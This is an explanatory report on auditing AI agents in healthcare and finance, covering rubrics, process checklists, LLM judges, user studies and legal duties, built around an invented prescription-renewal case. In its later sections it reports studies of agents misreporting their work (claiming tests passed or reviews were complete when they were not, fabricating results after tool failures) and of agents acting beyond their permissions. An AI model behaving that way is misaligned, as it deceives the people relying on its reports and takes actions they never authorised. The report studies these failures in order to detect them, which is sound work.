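# Expert audits and user studies of AI agents in healthcare and finance: what they measure and what they cost

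## What people can judge about an agent that automated tests miss

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools such as databases, calculators or prescription systems. People can check an ordinary chatbot's work by reading its answer, but an agent looks things up, acts on what it finds and changes records in other systems before it reports back, so its closing message covers only a small part of what it did. Agents now renew prescriptions, advise health workers and handle financial tasks. Software can test much of this work automatically, but the rest needs judgment from professionals who check how the agent worked and from users who have to understand what it tells them and act on it.

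Take an invented case. A 61-year-old woman has used lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for years, as two 10 mg tablets each morning. She is running out and asks her clinic's agent to renew it. The agent should work through five steps:

1. It opens her record and confirms her identity and current prescription.
2. It retrieves her latest blood pressure readings and blood tests, because lisinopril can raise potassium and affect the kidneys.
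3. It runs an interaction check against everything else she takes.
4. It sends the renewal to the pharmacy, now as one 20 mg tablet a day, which is the same daily dose.
5. It writes to tell her that the renewal is ready.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its work on a case, including every message, tool call, tool result and the final output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of things when the agent stops. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

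The renewal could go wrong in at least two ways without changing the outcome. The agent might skip the drug interaction check. For most patients this makes no difference, because the check would have found no problem. But if another doctor prescribed this woman spironolactone last month, she now takes two drugs that each raise potassium, and together they can raise it enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. Or the agent might do everything else correctly and then write, "Your lisinopril is ready. Keep taking it as usual." She usually takes two tablets, but the new ones are twice as strong, so she would take 40 mg a day instead of the 20 mg her doctor intended.

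### What each method would catch

An automated metric is a score that software computes without a human judging the case, such as the share of tasks an agent completes. Here the software would check the pharmacy's system, find the right patient, drug and daily dose, and record a success in both versions of the story. A programmer could easily add a rule that the interaction tool must run before the order goes out. The rule would catch the skipped check every time, but only if someone who knows prescribing had thought to ask for it. The rule would not show whether the agent took the tool's result into account.

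In an expert audit, people qualified in the field review an agent's cases against written criteria. A pharmacist reading the trajectory would notice the missing interaction check and could say how much it matters for a woman on spironolactone. The pharmacist might also dislike the phrase "as usual", but could only guess how the patient would read it.

In a user study, the people an agent serves use it while researchers measure their behaviour, understanding and opinions. Suppose an agent renews a woman's prescription but skips a check, and she misunderstands how many tablets to take. Researchers can discover the misunderstanding by asking how many she will take tomorrow, but she can't tell them about the skipped check because she has no way of knowing about it. She would probably rate the service highly, since the renewal was quick and the message was friendly. Satisfaction alone is therefore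 a poor guide, so researchers also look for calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong.

An LLM judge is a language model that applies the written criteria, called a rubric, in place of a human reviewer such as the pharmacist, and it costs less. The problems it can catch depend heavily on how much of the trajectory it receives.

### Right results by the wrong route

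A published experiment tested an error similar to the skipped check. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started from correct runs on MedAgentBench, a set of physician-written tasks on a simulated health-record system, and planted a single error in each of 416 copies. In 38 of the copies, Ghafouri deleted a laboratory check that should have come before an order and left the order in place. The benchmark's grading software passed all 38.

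Six LLM judges were equally blind when they received only the task and the final answer. Ghafouri scores a judge by how much more often it flags the faulty copy than the correct original:

Δ = P(flag | faulty copy) − P(flag | correct original)

A judge that flags everything therefore gets a Δ of zero. If the deletion leaves the final answer unchanged, a judge that sees only that answer receives the same text twice, so the two probabilities are equal and Δ is zero however capable the judge. Across all the errors that left the answer unchanged, the measured Δ was −0.01, and the judges also flagged 56% of the correct runs. When given the full trajectory, the same judges caught 95% of the deleted checks on average.

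A judge with the whole record comes close to matching the pharmacist at catching missing checks. It does much worse when the agent misquotes a value from the record; the judges caught 49% of those errors. Ghafouri also read 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine where the judge had passed the run even though its explanation mentioned the contradiction.

Planted errors show what a test can detect but not how often agents go wrong unaided, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Ghafouri ran a stricter rule-based checker over unaltered runs that the benchmark had passed. In a few of them, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking workflows and grades their conduct separately from their main decision. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act as advocates for patients, and most of the permission failures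 concern the patient's consent. The highest estimate comes from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on customer service in six regulated fields. In its opening example, a bank customer disputes a transaction by phone. Two agents file identical disputes, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as the US rule Regulation E requires in that situation.

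| Source | Work | Runs with the right outcome | Of these, runs that failed on process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri | Health-record tasks | 587 | 9 (1.5%) |
| *Bank-World* | Banking workflows | 574 | 58 (10%) |
| *BABA-Bench* | Patient advocacy | 921 | 254 (28%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Regulated customer service | 582 | 466 (80%) |

Much of this spread probably reflects how strict the criteria are, as well as how the agents behave. Ghafouri's checker applies a handful of clinical rules to short tasks. In CXBench, a single failed item, however minor, fails the whole process grade. Difficulty also matters. In BABA-Bench, the share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones. A broken rule does not necessarily mean harm. Bank-World counts some runs as conduct failures because they lacked evidence that an edit was permissible. Two of the 25 tasks behind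 its figure also account for 31 of the 58 failures.

A person has to judge which of an agent's failures are serious and which are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service, in which an agent cancelled two duplicate bookings at a customer's request and earned a perfect outcome score. The paper's automated tool found that the agent had never gone back to confirm the cancellations. It also flagged the agent for telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. Failing to confirm a cancellation could leave a customer paying for a flight she thinks she has cancelled, while the remark about the itinerary is unlikely to hurt anyone.

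In the renewal, it doesn't matter whether the agent reads the blood tests before or after the interaction check, but the patient is owed the check itself. Anthropic warns that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". One of its models "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The advice is sound for software, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but it applies less well to the renewal, where grading should also cover whether the agent ran the check.

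*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route (2026)* uses an LLM judge to assess every decision in an agent's clinical cases. The judge is instructed to accept any clinically defensible alternative, and clinicians are used to calibrate its results. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently score each decision point in a sampled case, in time order, seeing only the evidence available at that moment. This guards against hindsight, because reviewers who know the final diagnosis tend to blame earlier decisions that were reasonable at the time.

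A clinician reviewing the record of an agent's actions may often find several errors in one case. *PhysicianBench* (2026) reproduces the record of an agent managing a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands underperform because of a problem in the pituitary. The agent retrieved the right records, but mistook the condition for a disease of the adrenal glands themselves and recommended a drug that she did not need and could raise her blood pressure. Its written plan also included an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but the agent never placed the order. Anyone reading only the plan would assume that it had.

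### What the user took away

The message about the lisinopril is a harder problem because every word of it is defensible. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Task scores miss cases where the agent makes a correct database entry but gives the user wrong information. Cao, Driouich and Thomas used an LLM judge to re-grade three models' successes on τ-bench, a test built around airline and retail customer service. They found violations in 27–78% of those successes, some in what the agent did and some in what it told the customer. Their checks compare the agent's statements with its data and policies. "Keep taking it as usual" might well pass those checks, since the daily dose has not changed and the mistake lies in how the reader understands the message.

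Automated tests usually replace the person using the agent with another language model, which is an unreliable substitute. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks (2026)* compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front, pushed back less when the conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Both studies concern shopping and travel, so they don't show how large the gap would be for patients. It seems unlikely to be smaller, because a simulated patient lacks a real patient's long-standing habits, such as taking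 two tablets.

### How a survey of the field divides the work

*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 agents that analyse data and distinguishes what user studies and expert audits measure. User studies measure satisfaction, trust and clarity. Expert audits assess the quality of the process, the choice of tools and compliance with the rules of the field, particularly in settings such as healthcare and finance. The survey calls these evaluations "indispensable" as a complement to automated metrics, despite their cost. It mostly asserts this rather than testing it, and analysing data is quite different from prescribing. Still, the distinction fits the renewal case, where the skipped check is a matter for an expert audit and the misread dose is one for a user study.

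*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents and found technical measures in 83% of them, human-centred measures such as trust and usability in 30%, and both in only 15%. Evidence on medication safety seems even more limited. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a systematic review that found just one study of AI systems in real clinical settings.

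*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run agents and found that 74% of 31 respondents relied on human review and 52% on LLM judges, with many using both. The human reviewers included operators and ordinary users as well as experts, so the 74% is weak evidence of how many teams commission a proper audit. Expert time is hard to get. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent 12 weeks with a team building a chatbot for teachers and found that its experts were tiring of repetitive tasks.

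### Why health and finance raise the stakes

When an agent writes faulty code, the program often fails to run and the developer knows within minutes. A medical error can take longer to notice, because a problem such as raised potassium may cause no symptoms until it is dangerous. An insurance team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* learns of its agent's mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or held-up approvals for patients. By then the agent may have handled thousands more cases the same way.

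Users also cannot be expected to catch the errors. People consult a pharmacist or a bank because they lack the knowledge or the access to do the job alone. The bank customer in the CXBench example does not know that the law entitles her to a notice, so she will not realize it is missing.

The law also governs how professionals do this work, whatever the result. Filing a dispute correctly but without the required notice may still be a violation, and blaming the software is unlikely to excuse it. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for wrong fare information from its AI assistant.

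### The decisions an evaluator has to take

Evaluators must first decide what to put in the rubric, including a checklist of steps the agent may not skip. Some of these steps come from medical or financial rules, which someone has to translate into things a reviewer can look for in a trajectory. Evaluators must then choose reviewers and measure how far they agree, because a score that depends on which pharmacist read the case is unreliable.

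The user study needs its own design for measuring trust, satisfaction and clarity, and earlier studies can show which problems only users reveal. The cost per case determines how many cases people review and how many they leave to software. If the agent is already in use, like the one in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the evaluator also has to work out how to keep auditing it while patients depend on it. Finally, the evaluator has to decide how strong a claim the evidence supports.

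## Writing a rubric for results, steps and tool use

A rubric breaks the question "Is this agent good?", which is too broad to score, into items small enough for a reviewer to check directly. Without one, two pharmacists could answer the question differently while agreeing about everything the agent did, because one might be thinking of the dose and the other of the wording of the message. Some items concern the result, such as whether the pharmacy now has an order for 20 mg of lisinopril a day. Others concern the steps, such as whether the agent read a recent potassium result before it sent the order. Items on tool use are more detailed, such as whether the agent gave the interaction checker the patient's complete list of drugs.

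### One set of scales, or new criteria for each case

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that talk to simulated patients, book appointments and request refills. It scores every conversation from 1 to 5 on the same six scales, which cover clinical safety, workflow accuracy, triage, helpfulness, task completion and conversational quality. Written descriptions define each score. In triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care, an agent normally has to ask at least one relevant clinical question before its recommendation to earn a 3, and two or three to earn a 4.

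General scales make cases comparable and can expose a weakness that nobody anticipated when setting up a particular case. All ten models in the study passed task completion in at least 93% of conversations, but triage pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%. Agents often processed routine requests, including refills, without asking patients on several drugs whether anything had changed. Someone writing a checklist just for refills could easily have left that question out.

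A single score can stand for very different faults. A 3 for workflow might mean that the agent used tools clumsily, or that it failed to notice a mismatch between what it requested and what the tool did. Averaging the scales can hide even a serious fault. Vatanparvar and colleagues force the safety score to 1 for certain errors, such as claiming to have messaged a doctor when no message went out. But safety carries only 2.0 of the 8.3 points of weight in the overall score. An agent with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would get (2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3, or about 4.04, while the best model in the study averaged 4.25. The researchers warn that the overall score is not a safety gate and advise inspecting each scale separately.

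HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written for individual cases. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, most of which came from language models. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something that the reply to the user's last message should contain or avoid. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that only 14% of the criteria can be used for more than one case.

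Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the arithmetic:

score = (points of all criteria the reply meets) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a man writes that his lips have swollen since he started lisinopril, a rare reaction that can be fatal if it closes the airway. A rubric might give 10 points for sending him to emergency care, 6 for naming the drug as a likely cause and 4 for telling him to stop taking it, and subtract 8 for suggesting that he wait. A reply that names the drug and tells him to stop taking it, but suggests waiting until tomorrow, scores (6 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 0.10. Without the penalty, it would score 0.50.

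A reply that only suggested waiting would score −0.40. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative score to zero, so this dangerous reply scores no worse than a blank one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official protocol, which keeps negative scores for individual conversations and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. If one reply scores 0.80 and another scores −0.40, the average is 0.40 under the first method and 0.20 under the second.

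Case-specific criteria catch errors, such as a missing referral or a wrong dose, that a single score on a general scale might hide. But they miss anything their author did not foresee, and they give little idea of what a good score would be. ClinConsensus, a set of 2,500 Chinese cases, has 30 yes/no criteria for each case. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers, and the average answer met about 10 of the 30 criteria. The low figure probably reflects the length of the list more than the quality of the medicine, since doctors rarely write down everything they consider. The paper therefore gives no credit for the first nine criteria a reply meets, so a reply that meets 20 scores 11 out of a possible 21.

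ClinConsensus weights all its criteria equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not reflect how much errors differ in severity. A reply that misses a dangerous interaction loses one thirtieth of the marks, the same as a reply with a lapse in tone. Longer replies are also likely to score higher, because they mention more and so meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

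These rubrics grade replies. *PhysicianBench* extends case-specific rubrics to agents, with 670 checkpoints across 100 tasks. The checkpoints cover whether the agent retrieved the right data, reasoned correctly from it, placed the orders and wrote sound notes. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks and judged whether the checkpoints were appropriate and complete.

A rubric for a renewal service can reuse most items because the job is much the same every time, with a few added for patients who have unusual risks. In ClinConsensus, physicians similarly gave simple cases more shared criteria and complex cases more of their own. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case.

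### Drafting and testing the items

"The agent handled interactions appropriately" is a poor rubric item because reviewers would have to decide for themselves what counts as appropriate. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, has its rubric designers write each item as a complete sentence, score it yes or no whenever possible, and test it on several AI-generated answers. It also helps to include the actual values. The drafting instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) recommend "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" over "mentions the creatinine value", which an agent could satisfy with the wrong number.

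Seeing a model's answers before drafting a rubric affects which criteria go into it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria before and after seeing a model's answers, and had five language models do the same. Experts concentrated on facts and on preventing misconceptions, often from the prompt alone. Lay users cared more about presentation and ease of use, and the models produced low-level procedural checks. After seeing the answers, all three groups shifted towards criteria about features the answers already had.

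That drift is a risk for anyone auditing an agent. A pharmacist who begins by reading trajectories in which no agent asks about new symptoms may never think to require that question. It seems wiser to have pharmacists draft the list from the task, then revise it after a pilot. Patients could help write the items about the message, since they may notice before a pharmacist does that "as usual" is ambiguous.

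*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) runs a quick test of the finished list by submitting an empty answer, which should fail every item. This exposes items that reward inaction. For example, an agent that did nothing would pass "The agent did not order a harmful drug". Such an item works better as a deduction for ordering the drug than as a reward for not ordering it. After this test, physicians mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure".

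### Scoring how the agent got there

The fullest case for grading the route comes from Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*. They call this process evaluation, meaning that reviewers judge how an agent reached its result separately from whether the result is right. They sort the errors they observed into four kinds:

- Skipped steps. The agent adds figures in its head instead of using a calculator, or reads a paper's abstract when it should have read the whole paper.
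- Inaccurate information. It visits the wrong website, or recalls an outdated fact from training instead of looking it up.
- Hallucinated actions. It pretends to have run code or read a page.
- Reasoning errors. It misunderstands the question, or fails to extract the right information from a long document.

The remedy they propose is a compliance checklist, a list of yes/no questions about the steps in a recommended protocol. A separate, shorter list covers the answer. As far as possible, each question stands alone, so an agent that goes wrong early can still earn credit for what it does properly later. The unweighted compliance score is the share of questions answered "yes". The weighted version penalises risky omissions more:

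weighted score = (sum of the weights of the steps carried out) / (sum of all the weights)

Gritta and colleagues tried this on a research agent run with three different OpenAI models. They wrote 99 compliance questions for 15 tasks from GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. Some GAIA answers have leaked onto the internet, where an agent can find them, so the team also wrote five new tasks with 34 questions. A language model answered the questions from the full trajectories and agreed with human annotations at least 94% of the time.

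| Model | Tasks | Weighted compliance | Unweighted compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | New | 79.8 | 82.9 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | New | 79.6 | 80.1 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | New | 39.7 | 43.8 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | GAIA | 82.6 | 83.1 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GAIA | 70.2 | 71.1 | 5 of 15 |
| o3-mini | GAIA | 44.3 | 51.9 | 6 of 15 |

On GAIA, o3-mini got one more answer right than GPT-4.1-mini despite a far lower compliance score. A difference of one question out of 15 is too small to conclude much from, and the models are now old. The study still shows that the method is feasible and that accuracy and compliance scores can rank models differently.

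In one of the new tasks, the agent must find the total points won by Formula 1 drivers older than 28 in the race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team, "Leave me alone, I know what I'm doing." The checklist has 12 questions. GPT-4.1 found the race, the results and the drivers, and gave the correct total of 46. But it did the sum itself instead of using the code tool, as the protocol required, and its weighted score was 84. GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake identifying the drivers and gave the wrong total, but scored 97. The agent running on o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, chose the wrong race and reported running a calculation that it hadn't run.

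GPT-4.1 failed one of the 12 questions. If GPT-4.1-mini also failed only one, as the paper's account suggests, both had an unweighted score of 92, and the whole gap between the weighted scores of 84 and 97 comes from the weights. In that case, the weights make using the code tool for a short sum about five times as important as picking the right drivers. Most people who wanted the answer would consider the drivers more important. Gritta and colleagues deliberately penalised tool violations more than reasoning errors, and they leave the choice of weights to experts in each field. A compliance score therefore measures how closely an agent followed a protocol, and its usefulness depends on the protocol and the weights.

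### A checklist for the renewal

Here is a possible compliance checklist for the lisinopril renewal, with invented weights. In this version the woman takes nothing that interacts with the drug, so the right result is a renewal at 20 mg a day. Three agents each miss one step.

| Step | Weight | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed her identity against the record | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
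| Retrieved her current lisinopril prescription | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved her latest blood pressure readings | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved her latest potassium and kidney results before ordering | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ran the interaction check on all her current drugs before ordering | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compared the pharmacy's confirmation with the intended order | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
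| Told her the new tablet strength and how many to take | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unweighted score | | 6/7 = 86% | 6/7 = 86% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Weighted score | 20 | 15/20 = 75% | 18/20 = 90% | 16/20 = 80% |

Agent A skipped the interaction check, which made no difference in this case. Agent C sent the "as usual" message. Agent B did all the clinical checks but picked the wrong entry from the drug list, a tablet that combines lisinopril with a diuretic. Comparing the pharmacy's confirmation with the intended order would have revealed the error. Agent B has the highest compliance score but is the only agent that ordered the wrong medicine, so the rubric needs a separate item that checks the result.

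The case also suggests that 2 points are too few for checking the confirmation. If that step carried 5 points and the interaction check 2, agents A and B would swap scores. No set of weights is neutral, since equal weights are also a choice. A clinic whose pharmacy repeats every interaction check might reasonably give that check fewer than 5 points. The evaluator can settle the weights before seeing any scores, publish them, and report the scores under both sets of weights.

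Averages over many cases can also hide failures. An agent that skips the interaction check in five renewals out of 100 and does everything else correctly has an average weighted score of 98.75%. Reporting the failure rate for each item makes the five skipped checks visible.

### Checking each use of a tool

An agent can fail a rubric item such as "Ran the interaction check" in several ways. It may never call the right tool and instead write "no interactions found" from what it learned in training, so a reviewer who sees that sentence should look for the matching call in the log. It may also call tools for no reason, which is easier to miss. Gritta and colleagues advise annotators to read each call's input and output, because even the best LLM judges can overlook needless tool use.

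The rubric also has to cover the inputs the agent gives each tool. Suppose the woman does take spironolactone, but the agent sends the checker a drug list from last year. The tool runs properly and reports no interactions. The agent would pass a rule that only requires the tool to run, and a reviewer who saw only the tool's answer would pass it too. The reviewer has to compare the list the agent sent with the list in the current record. For orders, software can do part of this work. PhysicianBench, for example, queries the record to check whether the drug, dose and frequency match what the task required.

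The agent also has to read the tool's result correctly. In PatientAgentBench, some agents repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3. Others asked for a particular time, got the closest available slot and confirmed it without checking that it suited the patient. An agent that misses such a discrepancy can score no more than 3 on the workflow scale.

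If a tool fails, for example because the interaction checker times out, the agent should say so and either try again or hand the case to a person. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most tool-use benchmarks give the same score to an invented result and an honest report of failure whenever both lead to a wrong answer. Gritta and colleagues' checklist has a similar gap, because a step is marked "no" if every tool it needed returned an error, even if the agent reported the error honestly. Adding an item on whether the agent reported tool failures would distinguish honest reports from invented results.

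The last check is whether the agent did anything without permission. An agent that may prepare a supplier's payment for approval has overstepped if it sends the money, even if the amount and the account are correct. Vatanparvar and colleagues give the lowest workflow score to an agent that books an appointment or refills a prescription without any confirmation from the patient. They give at most 2 to an agent that agrees on 2:30 p.m. with the patient but, after a tool error, books 9:30 a.m. without saying so. Permissions can come from the law, the clinic or the patient.

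Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, a benchmark whose 320 tasks include 40 in finance, treat severe violations as a gate:

task score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from tool errors)

Safety is scored either 0 or 1, so an agent that deletes data without authorisation or leaks private information scores zero overall, however well it did the rest. This suits the renewal better than adding safety as an eighth item on the checklist. If that item had a weight of 5, an agent that committed a serious breach but did everything else right would still score 20 out of 25, or 80%. Only serious breaches must count, because otherwise a trivial lapse would also reduce the whole score to zero.

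### Why reviewers need the log

All these checks depend on a record of what the agent sent to each tool and what came back. The agent's own report is a poor substitute. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' claims with their logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no command to do so.

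In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have reviewed more than they did. They gave agents running on 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing every file in a collection, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Agents failed to cover at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, left the gap undisclosed in another 213, and disclosed it in only 152. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

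Results on health tasks are better. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that the strongest models in PatientAgentBench never reported completing a task without a matching tool call, while one of the weakest often reported refills and appointments that did not exist. Task length may explain some of the difference between health tasks and file reviews, since a conversation about a refill takes a few turns and a file review can involve a great many files. A renewal agent's work is more like the refill conversation, while reviewing a year of someone's bank transactions is more like the file review.

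A reviewer also can't rely on the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. Gritta and colleagues instruct their LLM judge to check every claimed tool call against the log, and to give no credit for merely intending to use a tool. Human reviewers could also use the rule in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), which marks a run as fabricated if the log shows no tool output but the final answer asserts an action or result that could only have come from a tool.

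The log should hold the complete inputs and outputs of each call, in order, including errors. Summaries written by the agent are not enough. If the agent delegates work to other agents, the log should include their calls too. Smyth and colleagues had to collect these separately because some products store them elsewhere. Even a complete log can show that a potassium result reached the agent but not how the agent interpreted it, so the reviewer has to infer that from what the agent did next.

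### When several routes are sound

Anthropic's warning about rigid tests also applies to compliance checklists. Suppose the renewal agent opens the woman's blood tests and finds that her potassium is already dangerously high. It stops and passes the case to a doctor. Escalation, which means handing a case to a human instead of deciding it, is the right decision here. But the agent never ran the interaction check, saw no confirmation from the pharmacy and sent no message about tablets, so it scores 9 out of 20 (45%) on the checklist above, well below the agent that ordered the wrong drug.

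Gritta and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling it "a tricky balancing act" to write questions that are precise but allow flexible paths. Many of their items accept any of several tools. They suggest giving forgivable omissions low weights and reviewing the checklist regularly as tools change. They also recommend closely examining any run where the compliance score and the answer's accuracy diverge, because the agent may have found a new route that works.

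This answers part of the objection. Accepting several tools helps when agents find the same information in different ways, but it doesn't help an agent that rightly stopped halfway. The authors' checklists are also stricter than their advice in places. Some items require the agent to read a document at a specific web address, so an agent that read the same document elsewhere would fail. This can make sense in medicine or finance, where the protocol may require an approved source. For a general research question, it looks like the rigidity the authors warn against.

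One option is to leave steps and tool calls out of the rubric. The drafting instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* require each item to describe an outcome or clinical goal, "never a tool call, API name, or process step". Agents then don't lose marks for using an unusual method, but agent A gets full marks for the renewal even though it skipped the interaction check.

Wu and colleagues grade every turn on four general qualities instead of fixed steps, so an agent can take any route as long as each turn is sensible. A turn that doesn't serve the goal scores zero. Otherwise, efficiency and use of information each count for 40% of the score, and checking results counts for 20%. These weights would be odd for prescribing, where checking the order matters more than speed. Checking results was also the weakest of the four qualities across the 21 models they tested.

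For the renewal, a better criterion specifies what the agent must know before it acts and leaves open how it finds out. "Ran the interaction check" becomes "Before ordering, the agent had an interaction result that covered all her current drugs". An agent that found a pharmacist's check of the same list from the same morning would now pass, but Agent A would still fail.

The items also need conditions. If the last three apply only when the agent places an order, the agent that escalated is scored on the first four and gets 9 out of 9. PatientAgentBench, for example, doesn't penalise an agent for skipping questions when a patient has clear emergency symptoms, or for relying on data already in the patient's profile. An evaluator should still check how often agents escalate, since an agent could avoid the harder items by handing over every case.

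No list of conditions will cover everything, so reviewers could answer "yes", "no" or "sound alternative", giving a written reason for the last. If they keep choosing "sound alternative" for the same item, the evaluator should rewrite the item and rescore the earlier cases, because results from two versions of a checklist are not comparable.

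## Checking compliance with medical and financial rules

Reviewers can accept a sound alternative to a step that a clinic or broker chose for itself. They have less freedom over steps that the law requires, so those need separate rubric items. But laws rarely describe specific steps and are usually written in phrases such as "reasonable diligence", so an expert has to work out what would count as diligence in an agent's log.

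### Turning a duty into an audit item

An audit item for a legal duty needs the wording of the duty, the evidence in the trajectory that would show the agent met it, and a definition of a breach. US brokers who advise ordinary investors, for example, must follow Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires a broker to disclose fees and conflicts of interest in writing "prior to or at the time of the recommendation". The evidence is the time the customer received the disclosure and the time of the message that recommended an investment. If the disclosure came second, the broker has breached the duty.

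Software can compare the two times. But the same sentence of the rule requires "full and fair" disclosure, and only a person can decide whether a 30-page document with the sales charge on page 22 is fair. It makes sense to split the duty into two items so that a pass on timing doesn't hide an open question about fairness.

The most basic rule in healthcare limits who may prescribe. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on a licensed practitioner's order or as a refill the prescriber authorised. Software normally doesn't qualify as a practitioner under state law, although Utah's pilot lets an agent renew some prescriptions under an agreement with the state. Elsewhere, an agent renewing lisinopril needs a doctor's authorisation, and the reviewer has to find it in the log. A doctor's name on the order is weak evidence of authorisation,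 because the agent may have filled in that field itself.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message to them about clinical matters, and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional reads before they are sent are exempt. Before recording a missing notice as a breach, a reviewer therefore has to check whether a licensed professional read the message first.

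HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is similarly easy to misapply. Its privacy rule limits most sharing of patient data to the "minimum necessary", but the limit doesn't apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment. An agent may therefore send a patient's full record to a kidney specialist, but not to a billing company that needs only a date and a code. A reviewer who didn't know about the exception would report a breach in both cases.

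The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, if those professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on many low-risk products. Under guidance it revised in January 2026, the agency also chooses not to enforce them on some tools that give a professional a single recommendation. A trajectory can show that an agent went beyond its stated purpose, for example if a scheduling agent told a patient which dose to take, but it can't establish what the maker intended.

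Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give "specific" reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. If an agent writes the refusal letter, the language model can easily produce a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, that had nothing to do with the decision. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the letter's reasons with the factors that the scoring model returned.

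Brokers must also supervise the work that goes out in their name. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires them under *3110. Supervision* to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law.

| Duty | Words of the rule | Evidence to look for | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only licensed people prescribe | "practitioner licensed by law" | A doctor's approval or refill authority, logged before the order | The order carries a doctor's name, but no doctor authorised it |
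| Patients know that AI wrote to them (California) | "generated by generative artificial intelligence" | The message as the patient saw it, and any approval by a licensed professional | No notice or no route to a human, and nobody qualified read the message |
| Patient data stays private | "minimum necessary" | The data in every call to an outside system | The agent sends a whole record where two fields would do |
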